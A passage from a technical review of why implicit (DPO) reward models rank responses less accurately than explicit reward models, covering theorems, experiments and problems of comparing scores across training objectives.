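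The coefficients $\gamma^+$ and $\gamma^-$ depend on the judge's probabilities for its own answer, not on whether the tokens of the responses match. $\gamma^+$ lies between 0 and 2, so similarity to the chosen response never lowers the score. $\gamma^-$ lies between −2 and 1, and can be positive only if the judge gives some probability to answers other than "Yes" and "No".

If the judge considers only those two answers and is undecided about both training responses, the formula simplifies to

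$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{G}} \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\, \big\langle h_{I[\bar x, \bar y]},\; h_{I[x,y^+]} - h_{I[x,y^-]} \big\rangle,$$

where $p$ is its probability of answering "Yes" about the new response. This has the same form as the explicit model's formula, with the representation of the question in place of that of the response.

In the agreement experiment, judges also ranked the paraphrases perfectly. In the larger experiments, judges trained on math solutions reached 91.8% on RewardBench math, where implicit models were close to chance. Whether the network reads the response or has to predict it therefore seems to matter more than the extra output layer.

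### Two other possible causes

An implicit score differs from an explicit one in two further ways that could make it less accurate. It subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and it uses the representations at every position instead of only the last. An intermediate representation may be misleading because it depends only on the response up to that point. For example, a proof can look sound for ten lines and then end with an error.

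Razin and colleagues tested both possibilities by training two variants on UltraFeedback, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was an implicit model with no reference model, so that its score was just $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The other was an explicit model whose reward head received the average representation over all positions:

$$r(x,y) = \Big\langle u,\; \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} h_{x, y_{\le k}} \Big\rangle.$$

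The implicit model without a reference model and the explicit model given intermediate representations both behaved like the standard versions. The two explicit models were more accurate on reworded responses, and the two implicit models did about as well or better on math and code.

The one-step formula predicts the first result, since it does not include the reference model's probabilities. The result also adds to the evidence from RewardBench and RM-Bench, where evaluators left out the reference model only after training. However, this variant also omits beta, which makes the score 100 times as sensitive to changes in log-probability as in the standard setup. The test therefore changes two things at once, though the researchers found the same pattern for standard implicit models with betas from 0.005 to 0.1.

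Razin and colleagues point out that, despite the second result, relying on intermediate positions could still hurt implicit models in tasks where the last token can change the meaning of the whole response. The average also includes the representation after the final token, which an implicit score never uses. Both ablations used one language model and one training set.

### Longer responses

In real preference data such as UltraFeedback, almost every test response contains some tokens seen in training, and common words occur many times in both chosen and rejected responses. Two responses of 400 tokens each produce 160,000 terms in the double sum, some positive and some negative. Many of the matches involve commas and words like "the", whose effects will partly cancel between the chosen and the rejected response. The formula is still valid for a small step, but it's hard to use it to predict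 which of two long responses will gain more.

The results are correspondingly milder. On paraphrased UltraFeedback pairs, implicit models stayed above chance, well above the 2% in the agreement experiment. They did slightly better on the French and Spanish translations, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, because a translation shares fewer words with the English training data than an English paraphrase does. Translations may preserve other cues better than paraphrases do, such as names, numbers, list formatting and sentence order. If so, the number of shared tokens only partly determines an implicit model's accuracy.

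A larger dataset expresses the same preferences in more ways, which should make a model depend less on any one wording. This may be why Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on held-out pairs, and why the DPO policies that Zang and colleagues tested were not unusually sensitive to synonyms.

### Training the whole network

Razin and colleagues justify their assumption of fixed representations partly by noting that some explicit reward models perform competitively with a frozen network. This is reasonable support for the assumption in explicit models, but it does not show that the assumption is harmless for implicit ones.

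If training can also change the representation of the prompt, unseen tokens no longer stay tied. A step that prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ moves $h_x$ in the direction $U_{y^+} - U_{y^-}$, where $U_v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $v$. The logit of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle U_z,\; U_{y^+} - U_{y^-} \rangle.$$

This resembles the explicit model's formula, but with rows of the unembedding matrix in place of hidden representations. If the row for "Sure" is closer to the row for "Yes" than to the row for "No", and the row for "Nope" is closer to the row for "No", the implicit model can still learn to prefer "Sure" to "Nope".

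In an earlier paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed such effects when they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on a single Persona prompt with one-token responses, without freezing the representations. When "Yes" was the preferred response and "No" the rejected one, the tokens that gained the most probability included variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. These variants mean the same as "Yes" but were not in the training pair.

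Other pairs had the opposite effect. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most. After Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", it gave more probability to "No" and "Never".

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the rows are (−1, 0) for "No", (−1.3, 0.5) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate again represents agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.3, −0.5), which points toward agreement because "Never" is the stronger refusal. This term then raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.3 times the step size and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. *Unintentional Unalignment* attributes the shift to this geometry and finds that it is most harmful when the two responses in a pair are similar.

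The exact 50% in Theorem 2 therefore results from freezing the representations. In practice, an implicit model can carry a preference over to new words, but less reliably than an explicit one. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network adds terms to both formulas, which depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret. They argue that these terms do not cancel the effect, because their experiments trained every weight and still matched the predictions. The agreement experiment supports this argument well, but the results on translated text support it less.

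### Math and code

The theory gives no reason to expect explicit models to do better than implicit ones under a domain shift. The representations of math solutions may have little to do with the difference between good and bad chat answers, in which case training on chat would not help an explicit model score math solutions. This is consistent with the near-chance accuracy of chat-trained explicit models on RewardBench math.

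It does not explain why the chat-trained implicit models did much better on the same pairs. All their scores were zero before training, so their ability to rank math solutions must have come from training on chat. Preference training may make a policy more confident in general, which would lower the probability of text that was already improbable, such as a bug or a wrong step. The log-ratio would then partly reflect the raw log-probability, which ranks RewardBench's reasoning pairs fairly well. Measuring how closely the log-ratios of math solutions follow their log-probabilities under the reference model would test this. Razin and colleagues leave the question open and expect that factors other than token-level cues also affect how the two types of model generalize.

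## Other explanations for the gap

Reliance on exact wording is one of several proposed reasons why implicit reward models rank answers less accurately. The best-known alternative is that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognizing them. A proof and an experiment by Razin and colleagues are strong evidence against this explanation of ranking accuracy, although it may still explain why some policies write worse than others. Other researchers argue that implicit models need more capacity or more preference pairs, that policies can't express the true reward, or that training takes probability away from the chosen responses. The need for more pairs has the best support of these, but the same evidence is also consistent with reliance on exact wording.

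### The argument that writing is harder than judging

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why RLHF usually produces better policies than DPO, even though the reward model's scores can't contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs it learned from. They prove that the two methods have the same solution if training is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, but the results still differed in their experiments.

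One study trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries, using the same preference pairs and the same fine-tuned starting model for three scorers: an explicit reward model, a DPO policy, and a policy trained like DPO but without a reference model. On held-out pairs, the explicit model was the most accurate, followed by the policy trained without a reference model and then the DPO policy. The same order appeared when each scorer picked the best of N summaries, once N was large. This order suggests that the reference model helps only a policy that trained with it.

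Swamy and colleagues explain the order by what each model has to learn. An explicit model scores a finished summary, and the rule for doing so may be simple. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to know how good the possible endings are after each token. Leaving out the reference model and beta, the quantity it needs is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ continuing } (s,a)} \exp r(x,y),$$

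where $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and the sum runs over all complete responses that begin this way. This can be a far more complicated function than $r$. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, an explicit model will be more accurate after training on the same pairs.

To test this, they used the explicit model to rank 25 new summaries per post from the DPO policy, then trained the policy further on the best and worst of each 25. This raised the policy's win rate without new human labels. The win rate rose even when all the original pairs came from a single model, so the explicit model's advantage did not depend on more varied data.

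Two further experiments used tasks where writing is no harder than judging. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the extra training added about one percentage point at most. The second replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. A scorer needs that summary to compute the overlap, and a policy that has it can simply copy it. The extra training did not help here, although another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

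Both results fit the hypothesis, but they measure the policy's output, not how accurately the implicit model ranks pairs. The researchers also compared ordinary DPO with a policy that started from the same fine-tuned model but trained on new summaries ranked by the explicit model. The second policy's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher as they reduced the amount of preference data. One might expect the advantage to grow instead if the difficulty lies in learning a complicated function from few examples. Swamy and colleagues reply that the explicit model may learn a simpler rule when it has less data, which is possible but makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

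### Theorem 1: judging without being able to write

Razin and colleagues consider tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. They call a reward model a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect response to the same prompt, which gives it perfect pairwise accuracy. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can be a verifier while its policy almost never produces a correct response.

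The proof constructs the policy directly. It takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each correct response by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ and rescales:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \begin{cases} \exp(\delta/\beta) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one. Because $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, the total probability of the correct responses, $\mathcal{C}(x)$, grows by less than the factor $\exp(\delta/\beta)$:

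$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x) \le \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x) \mid x)\,\exp(\delta/\beta).$$

Suppose the reference model answers a hard problem correctly with probability $10^{-9}$ and $\delta/\beta$ is 5. Since $e^5$ is about 148, the policy needs to answer correctly with a probability of only about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. It would then rank every pair correctly but write a correct answer only once in roughly seven million attempts.

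A corollary extends this to problems of growing size. If the reference model's chance of success shrinks faster than any polynomial in the prompt's length, the policy's can too, even when the implicit model is a perfect verifier.

The result depends on $\delta/\beta$ being fairly small. The construction multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exactly $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, and any other verifier with the same margin must raise them by at least as much. If $\delta/\beta$ were 25, odds of one in a billion would become about 72 to 1, so a policy with that margin over every incorrect response would also generate correct answers nearly every time. DPO training can produce margins far larger than this on its training pairs. Accuracy requires only a positive margin, so the theorem still refutes the claim that a policy that scores responses accurately must also generate good ones. It does not show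 that training would produce a policy that does only the first, or how many pairs that would take.

### The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment

Razin and colleagues used a graph puzzle about Hamiltonian cycles to see what training does in practice. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits every vertex of a graph once and returns to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by looking up each step in the list of edges, but finding one is hard in general, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for large graphs.

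Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a graph with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that forms such a cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that does not. The researchers trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B with three random seeds.

| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
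| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | Cannot generate | 0 |

The implicit models scored cycles slightly more accurately than the explicit ones but never generated a correct cycle, even for graphs they had trained on. Results were similar at higher and lower learning rates and betas. Training can therefore produce a policy that scores outputs well but is poor at generating them.

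The puzzle favors implicit models. A scorer can verify a route one token at a time by checking that an edge connects each vertex to the previous one, and an implicit score is already a sum over tokens. All the answers also use the same few numbers, so the test pairs contain no unfamiliar words. Good results on the puzzle therefore don't imply equally good results on summaries or chat.

In the agreement experiment from the previous section, by contrast, writing "yes" or "certainly" is trivial, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Together, the two experiments show that a gap can appear when writing is easy and be absent when it is hard.

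### What the reply leaves open

Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to ranking accuracy. They accept that the difference in difficulty between writing and judging may explain why policies trained with DPO often write worse than policies trained with RLHF. Most of the experiments by Swamy and colleagues measure this difference in writing quality. A model's scoring and writing abilities can also differ outside puzzles. In the math experiments of Yuan and colleagues, the DPO-trained model was the best at choosing solutions but the worst at solving the problems.

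Scoring may still be harder for an implicit model, even though it does not have to learn to generate good responses. It has to spread its score for a whole response over the probabilities of individual tokens, which might require a larger network or more preference pairs than an explicit model needs. Theorem 1 does not address either requirement.

### Model capacity

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a workshop paper from the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, attributes the gap to capacity. According to its abstract, experiments show that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. The abstract also attributes inefficient learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens. It gives no figures and has a "citation needed" placeholder instead of a source for its claim that implicit models generalize worse,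 so the paper is best treated as preliminary.

A result from Swamy and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support. They found that an explicit reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the size of the policy. Judging summaries apparently takes little capacity, at least with a reward head.

Limited capacity explains other results less well. Razin and colleagues' implicit models fit nearly all their training pairs, and Zhang and colleagues' implicit model memorized the random labels it was trained on, so these models had enough capacity to fit their data. A capacity limit should also matter less in larger networks, but Lin and colleagues found no clear trend with size.

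The workshop paper proposes removing the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Taken literally, this makes a response's score a sum of logits, which, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the one-step analysis from the previous section, with the representations fixed, raising the logit of "Yes" would no longer lower the score of "Sure". But it wouldn't raise that score either, so two unseen words would still be tied. An improvement from this change would therefore support the account based on wording as much as the one based on capacity. The sum of logits is also no longer the log-ratio of a policy, so the score would lose its connection to the RLHF objective.

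### The number of preference pairs

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues argue that implicit models need more data than explicit ones even when both can represent the true reward. In their example, responses have two tokens, and the true reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that describe it, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. An explicit model can exploit this by looking for a rule that uses few features.

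A policy can't do so as easily. The probability it gives to the first token must also reflect how good the possible second tokens are, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. This adds a term that can involve all $d$ features even though the reward does not. Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function".

Their theorem bounds the average squared error in the reward margins after training on $n$ pairs. The last column uses a million pairs and 1,000 features, 10 of which matter, and ignores constant factors.

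| Model and method | Bound on the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, best rule with at most $k$ features | At most $k \log d / n$ | 0.00007 |
| Explicit, penalty on the size of the weights | At most $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.008 |
| Implicit, any method | At least $d/n$ | 0.001 |

The first row shows a large advantage for the explicit model, but finding the best rule of this kind can require searching many combinations of features. The method in the second row is fast to compute, but its bound is higher than the implicit model's. This is true beyond the example, because the lower bound in the third row holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, where it is always below the bound in the second row. An upper bound can be loose, so the faster method may still do better than the implicit model in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

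Razin and colleagues object that the result relies on unusual reward models and an estimation method designed for one particular reward. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is specific and that they tailored their estimators to the task. In a simpler linear model that other theorists have used, they find no difference in the number of pairs needed.

Their experiment is closer to practice. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. The models used the same settings and all reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. Explicit models learned more from small samples with both kinds of label.

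This is some of the direct evidence missing from the comparison between Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues. It matches the pattern in that comparison, where the implicit models trailed further behind after training on the smaller sample of UltraFeedback. But the new experiment used one small model and stopped at 9,000 pairs. It also can't show why implicit models need more data, because a model that depends on exact wording would need more pairs too.

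### Rewards that a policy cannot express

More data doesn't help if no setting of the policy's weights produces the right implicit reward. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee show that DPO then learns the closest reward the policy can express, and that closeness depends on which pairs are common in the data.

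The paper's example has three responses, A, B and C, and a policy with a single weight. Increasing the weight multiplies A's probability relative to C by some factor and divides B's by the same factor. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability. The next table shows the implicit rewards that DPO reaches with unlimited, correctly generated Bradley-Terry labels, omitting a constant shared by all three responses. The last column, where all pairs are equally common, is an additional calculation.

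| Response | True reward | Nearly all pairs compare A and C | All pairs equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | −0.43 |
| B | 3 | −1.0 | 0.43 |
| C | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

When most pairs compare A with C, the policy correctly learns that A is better. But raising A necessarily lowers B, so B, the best response, ends up with the lowest score and only one of the three pairs is in the right order. When all pairs are equally common, B comes first and two pairs are in the right order. In the first case, the policy's average true reward also falls, from 2.00 to 1.97 with a beta of 10. RLHF with the true reward would move the weight the other way and raise the average reward.

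An explicit model restricted to the same three-way pattern of scores would make the same mistakes. For misspecification to explain the gap, reward heads must be able to express human preferences better than policies of similar size. Shi and colleagues think this is typical, because a policy has to encode the value of every partial response. But the reward model can also be the more limited of the two. In their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF did better than DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last layers of the reward model.

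Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fitted rewards are not limited to those the policy can express. They report that it consistently beats DPO at matching held-out human preferences. We would expect this if misspecification reduces accuracy, though the extra variables could help for other reasons. In large networks, both implicit and explicit reward models can order nearly all their training pairs, so misspecification does not show up in the training data. If misspecification matters in these networks, it must affect the scores of other responses.

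In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticize replacing the reward with a log-ratio. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO or a related method improves a policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model was ideal. The log-ratio is zero wherever the policy matches the reference model, so the loss pushes the policy away from the reference model even where no correction is needed.

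For example, suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and that the ideal policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Even if the reference model already gives these probabilities, DPO with a beta of 0.1 would raise the probability of A to more than 0.999, which is bad for a policy meant to reflect the range of people's preferences. The new policy's scores would still be exactly right, because the Bradley-Terry model converts its reward margin of 0.85 back to 70%. The objection of Hu and colleagues therefore concerns the policy's output and does not explain a gap in ranking accuracy.

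### When chosen responses lose probability

During DPO training, the probability of the chosen response often falls, while that of the rejected response falls even more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement and show that it can do serious harm. When they trained models to refuse unsafe requests, probability could shift from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning.

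The researchers use the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity), which they compute from the network's hidden representations, to find the pairs of similar responses that do the most harm. In their experiments, removing the pairs with the highest length-normalized scores from the training data prevented the harmful shift.

Displacement by itself doesn't lower accuracy on the training pairs. If the chosen response's log-ratio is −5 and the rejected one's is −12, the chosen response still ranks higher, by a margin of 7. The problem is that the implicit rewards rise for the responses that gain the lost probability. In the three-response example by Im and colleagues, the log-ratios after training are −1.39 for the rejected response, −0.41 for the chosen one and 0.85 for the unrated one, which therefore gets the highest score.

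An explicit model can also misjudge a response that nobody rated, but its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so lowering two of them doesn't force another up. Displacement could therefore contribute to the gap on unfamiliar responses, especially when a scorer has to choose among many candidates. None of these experiments measures how much it contributes. A test could check whether the responses that an implicit model ranks too high gained probability during training, and whether filtering out pairs of similar responses makes its rankings more accurate.

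Displacement may also help explain the Hamiltonian-cycle result. A policy can widen the margin between correct and incorrect orderings while assigning most of its probability to text that appears in none of the pairs. It would then rank the test pairs almost perfectly but still never write a cycle.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of these explanations can be true at once. Dependence on wording could be the reason why implicit models need more pairs, and displacement could add errors on responses unlike those in the training data. They do make different predictions about when the gap should shrink:

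| Proposed cause | With many more pairs | With larger networks | With one-word answers not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on exact wording | Shrinks as the data cover more wordings | No clear prediction | Remains |
| Learning the value of partial responses | Shrinks | No clear prediction | Disappears |
| Too little capacity | Remains | Shrinks | No clear prediction |

The last column is the clearest test of these explanations. One-word answers have no partial responses to evaluate, so Swamy and colleagues and Shi and colleagues would both expect the two types of model to learn equally well. The theory of Razin and colleagues predicts that implicit models will still do poorly on unseen words.

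The two-word summaries of Swamy and colleagues would be a good starting point, because the data and training procedure already exist. Researchers could measure the pairwise accuracy of both types of scorer separately on test pairs whose words appear in the training responses and on pairs whose words do not. Repeating this with different amounts of data and several network sizes would test the other two columns. A gap only on unfamiliar words would suggest that wording is the main cause. If both scorers were equally accurate on all two-word summaries but differed on full-length ones, the difficulty of valuing partial responses would be the better explanation.

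## When scores from different training objectives can be compared

The experiments that could separate these explanations all measure pairwise accuracy, which depends only on how a model ranks two responses to the same prompt. This ranking is one of the few properties that can be compared directly between explicit and implicit scores. Their margins, averages and losses are on different scales, and neither type of score has a zero point that stays the same across prompts. Comparing accuracies can still mislead if the two models differ in more than how they compute the score, or if the test set is too small to measure the gap between their accuracies reliably.

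### What a change of scale leaves alone

Applying a strictly increasing function $f_x$ to a score $s(x,y)$ preserves the order of the responses to each prompt $x$, even if the function differs between prompts. Changing $\beta$ multiplies all the scores by a positive number, and including $\beta \log Z(x)$ adds a constant for each prompt, so neither affects pairwise or best-of-N accuracy. This is why Lambert and colleagues can score DPO policies without knowing $\beta$ or $Z(x)$. Averaging over length or leaving out the reference model, however, can change the order, because the adjustment depends on the response.

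Other quantities survive some of these changes and not others:

| Quantity | Adding a constant for each prompt | Multiplying all scores by one positive number | Applying one increasing function to all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy | Same | Same | Same |
| Which of two margins is larger | Same | Same | Can change |
| Size of a margin, loss | Same | Changes | Changes |
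| Margin divided by the standard deviation of all scores | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Order of responses to different prompts | Can change | Same | Same |
| Average score, share above a fixed cutoff | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The Ties category of RewardBench 2 depends on the second row. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the margin between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 4, "green" 3 and "brown" 1.5. It passes because the margin between green and brown (1.5) is larger than the margin between red and green (1). Doubling all the scores wouldn't change that, but replacing them with their exponentials (54.6, 20.1 and 4.5) would make the model fail. Ties is a reasonable test for comparing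 explicit models with DPO policies because their shared loss puts both on a log-odds scale. A generative judge's result may depend on whether the evaluator uses the probability of "Yes" or its log-odds.

Raw scores are much less informative. Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores of several explicit models on RewardBench and found that few followed a normal distribution and even fewer were centered on zero. Malik and colleagues consider raw rewards from different models incomparable, even among explicit models. To find which language models' answers various reward models favored, they ranked the scores for each prompt and averaged the ranks.

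Losses have the same problem. If an implicit model misorders a pair by 30 in log-ratio, the loss on that pair is 30 at a beta of 1, 3.05 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.85 at a beta of 0.01. The mistake is the same each time, so a lower test loss for one type of model may reflect only its scale.

### Two prompts with the same implicit rewards

Suppose that beta is 1, each of two prompts has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5. The optimal policy then has these implicit rewards:

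| Prompt | Response | True reward | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 0.27 | −0.62 |
| 2 | C | 1 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| 2 | D | 0 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

The term $\log Z(x)$ is 4.62 for the first prompt and 0.62 for the second, and subtracting it removes the whole difference between the two prompts. Both margins are still 1. But a developer who kept only training responses with a positive implicit reward would keep C and discard B, although B is better than C by 3.

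An explicit model could output scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0, but scores of −2 and −3 for A and B would fit the preference pairs just as well, because the pairs don't determine the prompt's offset, the constant added to the scores of all its responses.

Training still gives each prompt some offset. In the simplified setting with fixed hidden representations, each update moves the reward head along the difference between the representations of a chosen and a rejected response. A prompt's offset then rises if its responses generally resemble chosen responses to other prompts. This could be useful, since excellent answers to two different prompts might both score highly for that reason. But the resemblance could equally come from a topic or format that happened to be common among chosen responses. A single cutoff on explicit scores may therefore work, but a developer would need labels that compare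 answers across prompts to find out. A single cutoff is less likely to work for an implicit model, because at the optimum the normalization constraint removes the part of the reward shared by all responses to a prompt.

Labels for single responses, such as right or wrong, do give an explicit model a zero point. With the cross-entropy loss, a score of 0 means a 50% chance of being right. An implicit model trained the same way still has to satisfy the normalization constraint. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the constraint implies

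$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y) \mid y \text{ is correct}\big] \le \beta \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

With a beta of 0.05 and a problem that the reference model solves half the time, correct solutions can have an average score of at most 0.035, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.51. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, the maximum average score is 0.23, which gives a probability of 0.56. The model could therefore rank every solution correctly and still give almost useless probabilities, and a fixed cutoff would treat easy and hard problems differently.

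### When the sigmoid of a margin is a probability

The Bradley-Terry loss gives $\sigma(\text{margin})$ a definite meaning. If 75% of raters prefer one response to another, the average loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, or 1.10, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is 0.75. This is true for explicit models and for DPO policies, provided the evaluator includes the beta from training. Other losses are lowest at other margins:

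| Training loss | Best margin at 75% preference | Sigmoid of that margin |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Bradley-Terry, or DPO | 1.10 | 75% |
| SimPO with a target margin of 1 | 1.78 | 86% |
| IPO, with the log-ratio difference multiplied by beta | 0.25 | 56% |

For IPO, adding 0.5 to the scaled margin gives the preference probability. A unanimous preference corresponds to an IPO margin of only 0.5, which the sigmoid used for DPO would convert to 62% instead of 100%. An IPO policy can therefore seem to have weaker preferences than a DPO policy that has learned the same ones.

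KTO allows no such conversion. Suppose raters call a response desirable 75% of the time and undesirable otherwise, and the two labels have equal weight. With $v$ for the expression inside KTO's sigmoid, the average loss is

$$0.75\,\big(1 - \sigma(v)\big) + 0.25\,\sigma(v) = 0.75 - 0.5\,\sigma(v),$$

which keeps falling as $v$ grows. The same happens at 51% or 99%. Once the sign is right, the loss pushes the score as far as it will go, so the size of a KTO margin says little about how many raters agree.

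Under the cross-entropy loss for right and wrong answers, $\sigma(\text{margin})$ has another meaning, distinct from the probability that a person would prefer the first response. If each score is the log-odds that its response is right, and the two outcomes are independent, $\sigma(\text{margin})$ is the probability that the first response is right, given that exactly one of them is.

All of this describes the lowest possible loss, and a trained model can be far from it. The implicit models of Razin and colleagues ranked only 65% of new chat pairs correctly. If a model with that accuracy had a typical margin of 3, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 95%, it would be badly overconfident.

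To check a model for overconfidence, an evaluator needs labeled pairs held out from the model's training data. Among the pairs for which the model predicts a 70% preference, about 70% should go the predicted way. If they don't, the evaluator can divide all the model's margins by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize the loss on the held-out pairs. For an implicit model, this is the same as choosing a new beta for scoring. Rescaling doesn't change the order of responses, and once both models have been rescaled, their losses on another set of pairs can be compared.

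### Dividing margins by their spread

Razin and colleagues deal with the difference in scale another way. They divide the absolute difference in reward between the two responses in each test pair by the standard deviation of that model's rewards on the test set. After chat training, this normalized margin averaged 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit models on the original UltraFeedback pairs. It was also larger for explicit models on reworded responses and under domain shift, and in all three categories after training on math.

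Dividing by the standard deviation removes beta but not the prompt offsets, which widen the overall spread without affecting any margin. In the two-prompt example, the standard deviation is 2.06 for the true rewards and 0.5 for the implicit rewards. Every margin is 1, so the normalized margins are 0.49 and 2.0, and the implicit model's preferences appear four times as strong even though they are identical to the true ones. In real models the distortion may be in the opposite direction, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Prompts with long answers can therefore have very different rewards from prompts with short ones, which would widen the spread and shrink the normalized margin.

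The absolute margin also doesn't depend on whether the model was right. On math and code, the chat-trained explicit models had the larger normalized margin (0.81 against 0.73) but were about ten points less accurate. A scorer that drew a random number from a normal distribution for each response would average $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13, which is higher than either type reached on the UltraFeedback pairs. The margin describes how a model spreads out its scores, which matters for reinforcement learning, but doesn't measure how good those scores are.

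Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the standard deviation would remove the offsets. But with only two responses per prompt, if all the margins were the same size, the normalized margin would be 2 whatever that size was. The correction needs several responses per prompt to be informative.

### What else differs between two models on a leaderboard

Accuracy avoids these problems of scale, but the cause of a difference in accuracy is often unclear. Malik and colleagues trained 120 explicit reward models in a controlled setup, and their results give an idea of how much factors other than the training objective matter. The scores below are averages over the six categories of RewardBench 2.

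| What varied | What stayed the same | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and number of passes | Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu preference data | 49.8 | 63.5 |
| Preference data | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 73.3 |
| Later training of the starting model | Llama 3.1 8B family, combined preference data | 64.9 | 72.8 |

The first range is somewhat exaggerated because its low end comes from training for three passes at a learning rate that was clearly too high. With the two lower learning rates, scores ranged from 57.2 to 63.5. All of these models have a reward head, yet the ranges are as large as many of the gaps researchers have found between explicit and implicit scoring.

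Lambert and colleagues list several reasons for caution about their own comparison, besides the undocumented reference models. Developers commonly train explicit models for one pass through the data and DPO policies for more. DPO also ties the policy to a reference model, while standard training of a reward head does not. Developers could use the same number of passes for both, but the reference model is part of what makes the DPO score implicit. Some developers may also have trained on the chat data from which the benchmark draws. A policy designed to work alongside a separate safety filter may do poorly on the safety section for reasons unrelated to its scoring method.

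Chat templates, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, can cause errors in both types of score. An explicit model computes its score at the last token, so if the end marker is missing, the score comes from a position the reward head wasn't trained on. An implicit score changes if the evaluator leaves the end marker out of the sum, and it can also be wrong if the policy and the reference model were trained with different templates.

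Scores also depend on which model wrote the test responses. Malik and colleagues found that explicit reward models rank text from their own starting model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. A DPO policy has a similar bias by construction, because its average log-ratio over its own responses is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is never negative. In 95 of RewardBench's 358 Chat pairs, the chosen response came from Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which is also one of the ranked policies. Its advantage was probably small, because it scores 97.5 on Chat, the same as the 7B version, which didn't write those responses.

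Tuning effort is harder to see from outside. Lin and colleagues report searching 27 combinations of settings for the implicit models and 9 for the explicit ones, because the implicit models have a third setting to tune, beta. Developers who submit to a leaderboard may have tried hundreds, including some chosen to score well on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect that this happened with the original RewardBench, because scores on it correlate less closely with scores on RewardBench 2 for outside models than for models they trained themselves.

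### How many pairs a gap needs

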